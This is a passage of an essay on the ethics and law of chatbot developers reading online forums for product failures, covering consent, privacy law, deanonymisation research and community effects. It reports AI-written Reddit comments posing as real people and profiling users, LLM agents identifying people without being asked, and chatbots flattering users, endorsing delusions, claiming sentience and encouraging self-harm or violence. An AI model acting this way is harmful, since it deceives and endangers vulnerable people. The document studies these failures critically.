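The consensus that researchers don't need consent to study public posts is also less firm than it sounds. Fiesler and Proferes noted in 2018 that American ethics boards disagreed about public data, although most respondents in a study of those boards thought consent was unnecessary. The common practice of not seeking consent relies on a narrow legal definition. As *r/ADHD* (2026) explains for its own collection of archived posts, a study falls outside US human-subjects rules if researchers don't interact with anyone and collect no identifying information. The same paper adds that members who discuss stigmatised experiences under pseudonyms still have an interest in privacy.

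The Association of Internet Researchers' guidelines start from the research project instead of a legal category. The third version, introduced by Franzke, Bechmann and colleagues (2019) in *Internet Research*, puts more emphasis on the separate stages of research and treats consent in very large datasets as a standard problem. Retraction Watch summarises the association's advice as a set of questions about what researchers ask, how they process sensitive data, and what risks arise when they store, combine and publish it. Considering each stage separately helps because the answer about consent can change from one stage to the next. A team that cannot ask millions of people before counting their posts could still ask the few whose stories it wants to tell in detail.

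Researchers can also ask permission from someone who represents the forum. In *The Provision of Social Support in an Online Support Forum for Caregivers*, the researchers concluded that they did not need members' consent because the forum was clearly public, but still got the community manager's permission. A manager can't consent on behalf of every member, but may know that a particular week is a bad time or that a particular thread is off limits.

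#### When the reader works for a company

The US rules set up review boards for university researchers. When company staff read forums to find faults in a product, a board may never review their work, and their employer may not regard it as research. The association's guidelines are only advice, and an internal reviewer depends on the company for a salary.

Rowe and colleagues also recommend their method to product safety teams, but their ethical reasoning was about a study that would produce a public dataset. In a company, the results would go to the business that the posts criticise, and might stay secret.

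A company could make up for some of this by writing down why it reads posts and giving someone outside the product team the power to stop the reading. Lobban and colleagues made one named person responsible for checking every future use of their data, to prevent what they call function creep. In a company, that person would have to refuse if, for example, another team wanted to use posts about relapse to predict which customers were ill.

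### From reading to intervening

Staff who read only totals, such as the weekly number of complaints about calorie numbers, do not single out any member. Reading a particular thread is more intrusive because a stranger closely studies what one person wrote. Staff can reasonably do this on an open forum to understand a possible failure if they have told the moderators, leave usernames out of their notes and follow the forum's rules.

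Researchers need permission to join a closed group, because its members have explicitly limited who may read their posts. An open group can also close later. Thomas and colleagues excluded posts from Reddit forums that, by the time of their analysis, had become private or been quarantined or banned by Reddit.

Posing as a member is worse, because people then confide in someone who does not exist. Developers would rarely have a good excuse for doing this, since they can test their own chatbots directly. An experiment goes further by changing what members read or do, so it normally requires their consent.

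#### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich both read and posted on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written arguments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

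For some replies, the researchers first had a separate AI model read a user's posting history and infer the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and had agreed to donate their data.

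The profiling involved only reading, but it targeted individuals and was a step toward influencing them. The researchers began intervening when they posted replies. Their false identities kept users from judging who was trying to persuade them.

In their defence, the researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The question is important, and the comments were persuasive. But needing to keep the AI secret from individual users doesn't explain why the researchers didn't tell the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum willingly helps researchers who approach it beforehand, but that it could not accept active manipulation.

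The university's ethics committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, so it could not guarantee participants those protections. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

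In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes when a study without consent might be acceptable. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the value of the knowledge should outweigh the drawbacks. Researchers should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to work there. In her view, the use of a fake trauma therapist in the Reddit study probably meant that its risk could not be called low.

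Individual consent would not have resolved every ethical problem with the experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI-written comments, argues that such experiments can harm a whole community and violate its shared norms, so future guidelines may need to require consulting the community. Even people who received none of the 1,783 comments may doubt whether later sympathetic replies come from real people.

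OpenAI had studied persuasion less intrusively using the same forum. According to the moderators, it used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and did not experiment on members without their consent. Nobody in the forum received a deceptive reply, though members may not have wanted a company to use their arguments.

### When a post suggests imminent suicide

Staff who have promised only to read may come across someone in danger. Suppose an analyst at a chatbot developer opens a post that is 40 minutes old. The writer says goodbye to the forum and mentions talking to the company's chatbot all evening. The account shows no name or location.

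The duty to respond to a post from someone in danger depends first on the post's age. Researchers often analyse posts months after people wrote them, when an urgent response can no longer help. *Like a Therapist, But Not* reports a decision not to contact users or intervene in discussions, which makes sense for an archive. A company that reads new posts every day might be one of the few reading when someone is in danger, so it needs a plan for responding.

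How an outsider should respond to a post also depends on the forum. The same researchers' collection averages more than 300 posts a day from r/SuicideWatch. That forum exists for people to express suicidal thoughts, and an outsider who treated every post as an emergency would overwhelm the people trying to help. A goodbye that ends a conversation in a software forum may be more likely to go unanswered than one on r/SuicideWatch.

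If the analyst does nothing, the writer keeps control and the forum keeps its privacy, and other members may already be replying. But every reader can assume that someone else has acted, and the writer may die while they all wait. Doing nothing is reasonable if the post is old or a moderator is clearly dealing with it, but not merely because the analyst's job is to look for product faults.

The analyst could contact the writer directly. This is quick, and a kind message might help someone who thinks nobody has noticed. But the message could also frighten a person in crisis, who learns from it that the chatbot's maker is reading the forum. Some people confide in a chatbot because they fear what might happen if they told a professional. An untrained analyst might also start a conversation they can't continue. If the company does write, the message should come from someone trained in crisis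 support who says honestly who they are and can stay in touch.

Alerting the moderators and the platform is usually the best first step. Moderators may know the writer and can reply as people the writer already trusts. The platform may have contact details that nobody else can see. But volunteer moderators may be asleep or exhausted, and a platform may send only an automated message or remove the post, which would cut the writer off from the people replying. The analyst should therefore alert both, ask for confirmation that a person has seen the message, and not assume that sending it is enough.

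Emergency services can reach someone in person but need to know where to go. If the writer has named a place and says that a suicide attempt is under way, the analyst should call at once. Without a location, the analyst would have to work out who the writer is from old posts, which resembles the profiling in Zurich and could send police to the wrong home. Even at the right address, an unexpected police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and in some countries attempting suicide is a crime.

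If a post suggests that its writer is in danger, a developer, unlike a university researcher, might be able to match it to a conversation in its usage logs and find the writer's name or billing address. This could save a life, but a wrong match would expose a stranger, and even a correct one would show every member of the community that the company can identify them. The company should decide in advance who may authorise such a search and how certain the danger must be.

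Lobban and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Their survey collected email addresses but not enough information to help someone in danger, so they removed the question about suicidal thoughts and listed sources of support. A developer looking for dangerous chatbot failures can't leave out suicide, but it can apply the same principle by making sure someone is available to respond to emergencies before it builds software to detect them.

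### The analyst's own exposure

Reading these posts can also harm the analyst. Software reduces how much people have to read, which is partly why Thomas and colleagues used language models, but they still reviewed roughly 3,000 posts themselves. When a developer is looking for at-risk users, a better filter also means that a larger share of the remaining posts is about people in crisis.

Some of the most useful analysts may also be the most likely to find the posts distressing. A person who has recovered from an eating disorder might see at once why a post praising "discipline" is dangerous, but also find it hard to forget. Lobban and colleagues offered everyone on their team, including staff hired for their own experience of mental illness, a plan that identified what might distress them, how colleagues would notice, and what they wanted colleagues to do. A clinical psychologist offered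 regular supervision to those who worked directly with posts and interviews. Lobban and colleagues point out that people trained in computing or linguistics may not expect to need such support, as health researchers might.

An analyst who has reported an emergency may never learn what happened to the person who wrote the post. A developer should therefore let the analyst stop reading for the day and talk to someone. It should also have a second person on call so that nobody has to decide alone at night whether to phone the police.

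## Privacy law, platform rules and the protection of identities

A forum member who posts under a username may still be identifiable from what she writes. Anyone who copies her posts, including a company looking for chatbot failures, also copies any identifying details in them.

### How a post can identify its writer

The quickest way to identify a forum user is to search for a sentence quoted from one of their posts. If a report prints a distinctive sentence, a reader can find the thread and open everything else the same account has posted. That account can also lead to others, since someone might use the same username on a recovery forum and on a photography site where her profile shows her face.

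Details that reveal little on their own can identify a person when combined. Suppose a writer mentions, over several months, that she is a nurse in a town of 50,000 adults, has twins and has coeliac disease. If 1% of the adults are nurses, 3% have twins and 1% have coeliac disease, and these traits are unrelated, the expected number of adults with all three is 0.15 (50,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.01), so anyone who fits is probably the writer.

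Language models make this kind of detective work cheap. They can also infer facts that the writer never stated, such as her country from how she describes her schooling. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real names. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

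The researchers note that these users were much easier to identify than most, since people who publish a link to their real name may not care about anonymity. In another test, they tried to match users' posts on Reddit's main film forum with the same users' posts on smaller film forums. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had discussed only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Someone who has described her recovery for two years under one username is probably far easier to identify than someone who opened an account to ask one question.

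In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined 1,250 anonymised interviews about AI and work that Anthropic had published. They verified 43 matches to participants (3.4%), though the true number might be higher because nobody has a complete list of participants. The interviews were not about illness, so the rate for a recovery forum is unknown.

### Matching a post to a chatbot account

A chatbot developer could identify the writer of a forum post by comparing the post with its usage logs. In an invented example, a user posts that a chatbot gave her calorie numbers for dinner last night, though she had asked it not to, and praised her discipline. If 1,000 conversations that day contained the same failure, one in 20 of those were about dinner, and the chatbot praised the user's discipline in one in 50 of the dinner conversations, only one conversation would match the post. The developer would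 then have the writer's email address, perhaps her payment details, and everything else she had told the chatbot.

A user's conversations with a chatbot may reveal more about her than her post does. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested what someone could infer from individual synthetic conversations. Nearly all of them exposed sensitive mental-health information.

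In the closest experiment on real users, *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to link anonymous conversations to earlier ones by known users. They did not use forum posts. They correctly linked at least one conversation for up to 10% of users in a large general collection, and for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of coding assistants. At the same setting, they wrongly matched up to 10% of people with no earlier conversations on file.

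If 500 of 1,000 anonymous writers had a history with the company, the general-collection rates would give up to 50 correct identifications among those 500. They would also give up to 50 false matches among the other 500, any of which could add one woman's relapse to another woman's file.

### Health information under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. It can apply to companies outside the EU if they serve people there or monitor their behaviour. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that cannot realistically identify anyone from it. A developer that holds the chatbot conversation that matches a post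 will find it hard to argue that it can't identify the writer.

To use a post, the company first needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one, but getting it from thousands of strangers is impractical, so the company would probably rely on legitimate interests. It must have a genuine interest, such as finding a dangerous fault, and need the data for that purpose, and the writer's interests must not outweigh the company's. The writer's reasonable expectations matter, so reading one thread about the product is easier to justify than collecting everything its author has written.

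Article 9 prohibits the use of health information unless one of ten exceptions applies, so the company needs an exception as well as a lawful basis. The category is broad enough that, in a 2024 case about a German pharmacy that sold through Amazon, the Court of Justice treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. A request to leave out calorie numbers, posted in an eating-disorder recovery forum, would probably count too.

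#### What a writer has "manifestly made public"

One exception covers health data that the person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the person must have clearly chosen, with full knowledge, to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. A post that anyone can read without an account seems to meet this test, but a message in a private group does not.

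Lawyers can still dispute whether a pseudonymous writer has made information about her health public, because she published the words but chose a username so that they would not be attached to her. The most sensible reading is probably that the exception covers the post as she published it, but not a connection between the post and her name. A developer that matches the post to her account creates information about an identified customer that she never disclosed. A 2024 ruling is consistent with this reading. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this did not permit Meta to use other data about it to personalise his advertisements.

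Another exception covers scientific research, but it requires safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, and routine product monitoring might not qualify. Even with an exception, the company must normally tell people that it holds their data, or publish a notice if contacting them would take disproportionate effort. People can object or ask for deletion, and the company must assess the risks in writing before using health data on a large scale.

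In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would narrow the definition of personal data for organisations that cannot identify anyone, and another would allow some leftover health data in the development of AI. Neither would help the developer much, because it may be able to identify the writer and would be collecting health information on purpose.

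#### Relatives described by someone else

If a husband posts that his wife believes a chatbot is a god, the exception for health information that people make public themselves does not apply, because she did not post it. The company must rely on another exception or remove enough detail that nobody could identify her.

The husband may have legal duties too. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written on her web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. The Court held that this was health data and that publishing it on the open internet was not a purely personal activity. The case shows why a relative's permission cannot replace the patient's.

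The GDPR does not protect the dead, though some countries have their own rules. A parent's account of a child's suicide can still contain protected information about the parent and any surviving siblings.

### US law and its changes in 2026

In the United States, protection depends largely on who holds the data and where they got it. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not cover forum posts or most conversations with general-purpose chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing customers' information with Facebook and other advertisers after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

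Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, requires companies to get consent before collecting health information they don't need to provide a service the person requested. It also covers health facts that a company infers, and it lets people sue. But it excludes publicly available information, so a company that only reads open forums may not be covered. Matching a post to an account would probably bring the company under the law, because it would then hold health information about a known customer.

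General privacy laws in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect in January 2026. Since April, Maryland's law has allowed companies to collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, and it bans the sale of such data. Connecticut broadened its definition of sensitive health data in July. New York's legislature passed a strict health-privacy bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it that December. The state laws in force also generally exempt public information, so the EU rules remain harder for forum research to meet.

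### Samaritans Radar

In 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans found out that people may object strongly to the use of their public posts, even by an organisation that wants to help them. On October 29, it launched Radar, a free app that scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and emailed the subscriber when it found one. The charity hoped that friends would notice cries for help they might otherwise miss.

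The app scanned the tweets of people who had not signed up for it, and it did not notify them. A few thousand subscribers were enough for it to monitor more than a million accounts. Samaritans argued that the tweets were public and that each alert went only to someone who could already see them.

Critics answered that the app alerted followers when someone seemed most vulnerable, and that those followers could include bullies or abusive former partners. People who wanted an exemption had to ask Samaritans for one, which meant identifying themselves to the charity. Critics also questioned whether the app could lawfully process information about mental health without consent, and the UK's data protection regulator made inquiries. Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

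A developer can avoid Radar's central mistake because it doesn't need to single out individuals. Its software can report that a chatbot has started giving calorie numbers against users' wishes without listing people with eating disorders. If the software ranked individual writers by risk, most of the objections to Radar would apply, and the developer would also have a commercial interest that the charity behind Radar lacked.

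### Reddit's and Discord's rules

Reddit's user agreement lets automated programs open the pages permitted by the site's robots.txt file, but it prohibits scraping (copying in bulk) without written consent. Reddit's developer rules, tightened in November 2025, require approval before anyone uses its data interface and a separate agreement for commercial use. Academic researchers apply through their own programme. The rules also prohibit trying to identify users or infer sensitive characteristics such as health, so a safety team that sorts posts by the writer's likely illness should get explicit permission.

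Google and OpenAI have had licensing deals with Reddit since 2024, but the contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover safety monitoring. A licence from Reddit also doesn't release a company from its GDPR duties to the people who wrote the posts.

Discord prohibits scraping without its permission, and its developer policy bars using message content to train AI models unless Discord agrees. A server's administrators can install a bot that reads messages, but widely used bots need Discord's approval to read them. Developers may use the messages only for the bot's stated function, so a bot that welcomes new members can't also collect their stories for a chatbot company.

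#### Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic

In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic scraped Reddit's content to train Claude. Reddit makes five claims under state law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass on its computer systems, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. The unfair competition claim rests partly on the allegation that Anthropic publicly said it followed robots.txt while ignoring it, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026).

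Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copyright. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent it back to state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that the ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Some sentences in the order read like findings against Anthropic, but they rest on Reddit's allegations.

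Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the case, again arguing that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims. The two sides argued before Judge Harold Kahn for nearly two hours on August 12, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule. In late September, Rijo wrote that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on their merits.

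A New York judge took a different view of similar claims in Reddit's case against the AI search company Perplexity and the data company SerpApi. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because federal law overrides them. The judge allowed Reddit to proceed with its claim that the companies evaded technical protections.

The case against Anthropic is about training a commercial product, so a ruling might not settle whether a company may read posts for safety research. But the privacy argument could apply to both uses, because if Reddit promises users that it will remove deleted posts, any company that keeps its own copies makes that promise harder to keep.

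### What each safeguard protects against

Collecting less is the most reliable safeguard, because a company cannot leak, sell or match information that it never stored. Staff investigating the calorie post need to know what the chatbot did and roughly when, but not the writer's username or her other posts. They might discard something useful, such as the fact that the numbers reappeared in a table, so they should be more willing to drop details about the person than about the chatbot.

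Removing names is necessary but gives weak protection. Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people. They masked names and similar identifiers in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary text, because the sample included only identifiable interviews and everyone in it had web pages to find. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy, but it would also make a safety report less trustworthy.

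Paraphrasing defeats a search for the exact words but does much less against a search by meaning. Pham and colleagues found that automatic rewriting had a negligible effect on their ability to link conversations. A better paraphrase also makes details less specific, for example by changing "eight months into recovery" to "in recovery". A colleague who has not seen the original can then try to find it from the paraphrase.

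To honour a writer's decision to delete her post, the company has to keep a link so that it can notice the deletion, but the link helps to identify her. It could keep the link for a few weeks while staff investigate, check it regularly, and then delete it together with the copied text. Only a general description of the failure and the synthetic test conversations would remain.

Short retention also protects users from events that the company does not control. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A buyer won the platform at auction in early December, subject to court approval. Character.AI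 said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data would move with the service, except for under-18s' accounts and data. If the court approves the sale, the conversations of adults who confided in a character could pass to a company they never chose. Lawsuits pose a similar risk. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI keep users' deleted chats for several months as possible evidence in a copyright case. Short retention helps only if the company deletes the data before such a dispute begins.

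A ban on account matching addresses a risk that only the developer poses. A written policy is not enough, especially if AI agents do some of the work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes identified people without being asked. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, the models named far fewer people, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. The developer should therefore keep forum material and usage logs in separate systems that no single analyst or agent can search together. It could allow a narrow exception for emergencies, approved by a named person outside the investigation.

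Keeping a safety project separate from marketing, training and enforcement prevents it from serving other purposes. Marketing staff could use posts about loneliness to target advertising, much as BetterHelp used customers' data. A model trained on the posts could repeat parts of them. Enforcement is a harder case, because a post about a workaround may reveal a serious gap. The safety team can describe the gap to others so that they can close it, but should not help them find and ban the person who posted about it. Otherwise members would learn that reporting a failure could get them banned.

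### The planned release of 575,000 summaries

Rowe and colleagues plan to publish summaries of the roughly 575,000 Reddit posts that their filter flagged, once a publisher accepts their paper. The original posts come from an existing collection that follows robots.txt and tracks deletions. The table compares the plan with the seven safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the researchers do | What remains |
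|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | They leave out comments and will not publish original posts | Every flagged post gets a summary, including many that may be irrelevant |
| Removing names | They anonymise the examples in the paper | Summaries may contain rare combinations of details |
| Paraphrasing | A model summarises each post in two or three sentences | A search by meaning might still find the original |
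| Honouring deletion | The source collection handles deleted posts | Anyone who has downloaded a summary can keep it |
| Short retention | They will use an open repository | Public copies could last indefinitely |
| Ban on account matching | Their ethics statement contains no such ban | A chatbot company could compare summaries with its logs |
| Separation from other uses | Their AI service does not train on the posts | Others could use the summaries for training or marketing |

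The researchers say that releasing only summaries prevents people from searching for the posts. This is probably true of searches for exact quotes, but the re-identification experiments give little reason to assume it is true of searches by meaning. Before publication, the researchers could ask people who had not seen the posts to find the originals of 300 randomly chosen summaries, then check their answers against the originals. If the testers found none, the true rate would probably be below 1%, but up to about 5,750 of the 575,000 summaries could still be traced to a post.

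The harm from being identified would depend on what the person had posted about. A summary of a post about an unexpected subscription charge could hardly hurt anyone, but one about a severe mental-health crisis or self-harm could hurt the person badly. Errors could also do serious harm, because some summaries describe a harm that was not in the post, and a reader who traced one to the person who posted might believe something false about that person's health.

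Publishing the dataset would let outsiders check the findings and let small developers learn about failures without collecting posts themselves. The researchers could keep most of these benefits by openly publishing the less sensitive summaries, but only counts for the crisis category. Approved researchers could read the crisis summaries under an agreement that bans matching and requires them to delete their copies by a fixed date.

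## What monitoring does to communities, and how members can take part

A developer can protect every writer's identity and still change a forum by acting on what it reads there. Suppose members share a workaround that keeps a chatbot talking when it would normally stop and show a crisis message. The developer finds the post and closes the workaround a week later. Members realize the developer reads the forum, so they invent new words for what they do or move to a private server. The developer's software still searches for the old words, so it finds fewer relevant posts. The developer also loses reports of chatbot failures, because members who only wanted to report them have moved too.

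Fewer detected complaints may then look like an improvement in the chatbot. Suppose members write 100 posts a month about a failure, and the software finds 90. If 60 of the posts switch to new wording and the software catches only one in five of those, it finds 12 of them and 36 of the other 40, for a total of 48. Complaints appear to have fallen by almost half, though the chatbot hasn't improved.

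### How moderation changed eating disorder groups

The best evidence for this loop comes from social media. Instagram blocked searches for some tags that eating disorder groups used and put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 for *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016). They found that members had responded with altered spellings, which grew more complex over time. Participation in and support for pro-eating-disorder content were 15% to 30% higher in groups that used these spellings. These groups also posted about self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than the wider community did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

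The most committed or most unwell members may simply have been the first to change their spelling, so the ban didn't necessarily make anyone worse. But anyone searching for the original spellings would have missed some of the most worrying posts. Two years later, *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) described users who avoided tags and other textual clues altogether. Adding new spellings to a word list won't help a developer find posts without such clues.

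*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared three platforms with different rules on eating disorder content. Twitter, now X, moderated it lightly. TikTok sent people who searched for certain harmful terms to mental health resources, and in 2018 Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders. The researchers used the same search terms to collect 2.6 million tweets and 14,816 TikTok videos, and sampled about 396,000 posts and comments from 46 Reddit forums.

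One study grouped Twitter users by who retweeted whom and used GPT-4 to summarise 200 posts from each group. Four of the ten largest groups promoted eating disorders, and their members mostly retweeted one another. On Reddit, eating disorder forums had many links to forums about fitness, dieting and mental health. TikTok's content leaned more towards recovery. In eating disorder groups on both Twitter and Reddit, posts were gloomier and replies warmer than in most other groups, so even the harmful groups seem to have given their members some support.

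Lerman and colleagues conclude that weak moderation lets harmful groups flourish. They may be right, but the study didn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether moderation changed what people said or just moved them to other sites. The sample began in 2019, so it excluded forums that Reddit banned in 2018, and some of their members may have gone to Twitter. On TikTok, the search would have missed harmful videos posted under terms the researchers didn't know.

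People in recovery seem to disguise their words too. Some TikTok users misspelled tags about recovery, perhaps to get past the filters. Software that scored posts for toxicity often flagged Twitter users who criticised pro-eating-disorder groups, because they swore. A developer that relied on such scores could discard posts by people who share its aims.

### What carries over to chatbots

These platforms restricted members' own posts, whereas a developer that closes a workaround changes the chatbot and leaves the forum post where it is, so members have less reason to hide. People who complain about a failure usually want the company to notice. Thousands of GPT-4o users, for example, protested under a public hashtag. People who share workarounds seem more likely to hide, whether they want harmful content or want back the support that a safeguard interrupted. No published study seems to have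 followed a chatbot forum before and after a developer closed a workaround, so nobody knows how often members would hide.

A community can also move for reasons unrelated to monitoring, as the Human Line support group did when it outgrew its Reddit chat. A developer that assumed every move to a private server was an attempt to avoid monitoring would be wrong about groups like this one.

### Fixes that take away support

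An overly broad fix can remove help along with the failure. A chatbot that refused to discuss food with anyone who mentions an eating disorder would stop giving calorie numbers, but it would also stop helping with dinner, and that help may be part of what keeps the writer of the invented post eating regularly. Lerman and colleagues note a similar problem on social media, where very strict moderation of health communities can silence personal stories and remove support.

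For chatbots, the evidence is mostly complaints. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, and users objected that they had not chosen the switch. Their objections show that they disliked the change, but not that it left them worse off. When Character.AI restricted users under 18 that October, Rowe and colleagues found a small rise in posts grieving for lost companions. Those posts may reflect teenagers who lost their main source of comfort, but counting them misses any who were relieved to stop.

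Crisis messages pose a similar problem. In the survey for *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, people with suicidal ideation preferred crisis replies less strongly than other participants did. This is a reason to offer other help alongside a phone number, but not to remove the number.

Before closing a workaround, a developer could ask members what they use it for, then keep the useful part. Chancellor's team suggested a similar approach for Instagram, which could leave the tags searchable but show links to help organisations on the page they lead to, and suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. The equivalent for a chatbot might be to continue a conversation about a user's bad week while declining the dangerous request in it.

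### Does being watched make people say less?

In *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they believed a computer was running it than when they believed a person was. A laboratory interview differs from a forum, where people already write for human readers. But the result fits the survey, in which some participants had turned to AI because they were afraid to tell a professional.

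For people with certain delusions, monitoring by the developer could do particular harm. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR report, describes James, who came to believe ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI and kept the plan secret because he thought the company would shut the chatbot down. If he had discovered OpenAI staff reading his forum, he might have taken it as proof that he was right. Instead, a newspaper article about Allan Brooks reached him, and he recognised his own experience in it. He then joined the support group Brooks had helped found and is now one of its moderators.

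Developers could measure whether monitoring makes members post less. If six forums agreed to let a developer read their posts, the developer could start with two and add the others over several months, while moderators counted posts in all six. If posts dropped in each forum after monitoring began there, that would be good evidence that members were holding back. A developer that read posts in secret would avoid this drop only until someone found out.

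### Nineteen people who gave researchers their chats

Researchers can ask people for their chat logs instead of reading their posts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues did this in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) to study delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's implausible beliefs over time.

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants. Volunteers could upload their chats, describe what had happened and skip any question. The Human Line Project supplied other logs after removing identifying details, with each person's consent. Relatives provided some logs. One of the 19 users had died by suicide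 while messaging the chatbot.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The shortest log has 125 messages and the longest has 121,415, or 31% of the total. To keep one person from dominating the results, the researchers calculated each person's rates separately and then averaged them.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 53 codes for behaviours that might appear in a message, then refined them to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, delusions, relationships, mental health and harm. The team used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the model's accuracy, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, but its accuracy varied greatly between codes.

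| What the message does | Average share of messages | Flagged messages that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
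| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance isn't. If only 4 in 13 flagged messages deserved that label, the true share would be nearer 12%. The raters also often disagreed about this label.

Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one passage of the paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17%.

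These last figures are uncertain, although one confirmed case of a chatbot encouraging someone to kill is enough to justify a fix. In the check of 560 messages, raters confirmed only three of the ten flagged as facilitating violence and three of the ten flagged as facilitating self-harm. Only two of the 19 users had sent five or more violent messages, so the percentages may mostly reflect what happened to those two.

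After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages at the same stage. A chatbot's affection might keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved might be more likely to express affection.

Many participants went through repeated crises while chatting, so Moore and colleagues infer that giving people crisis line numbers may not help everyone. This is plausible, but the logs can't show whether anyone called. The researchers suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. That would bring in a human, but a stranger would also be reading the chat, and three of the 19 users already believed someone was watching them.

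#### Why the rates say nothing about prevalence

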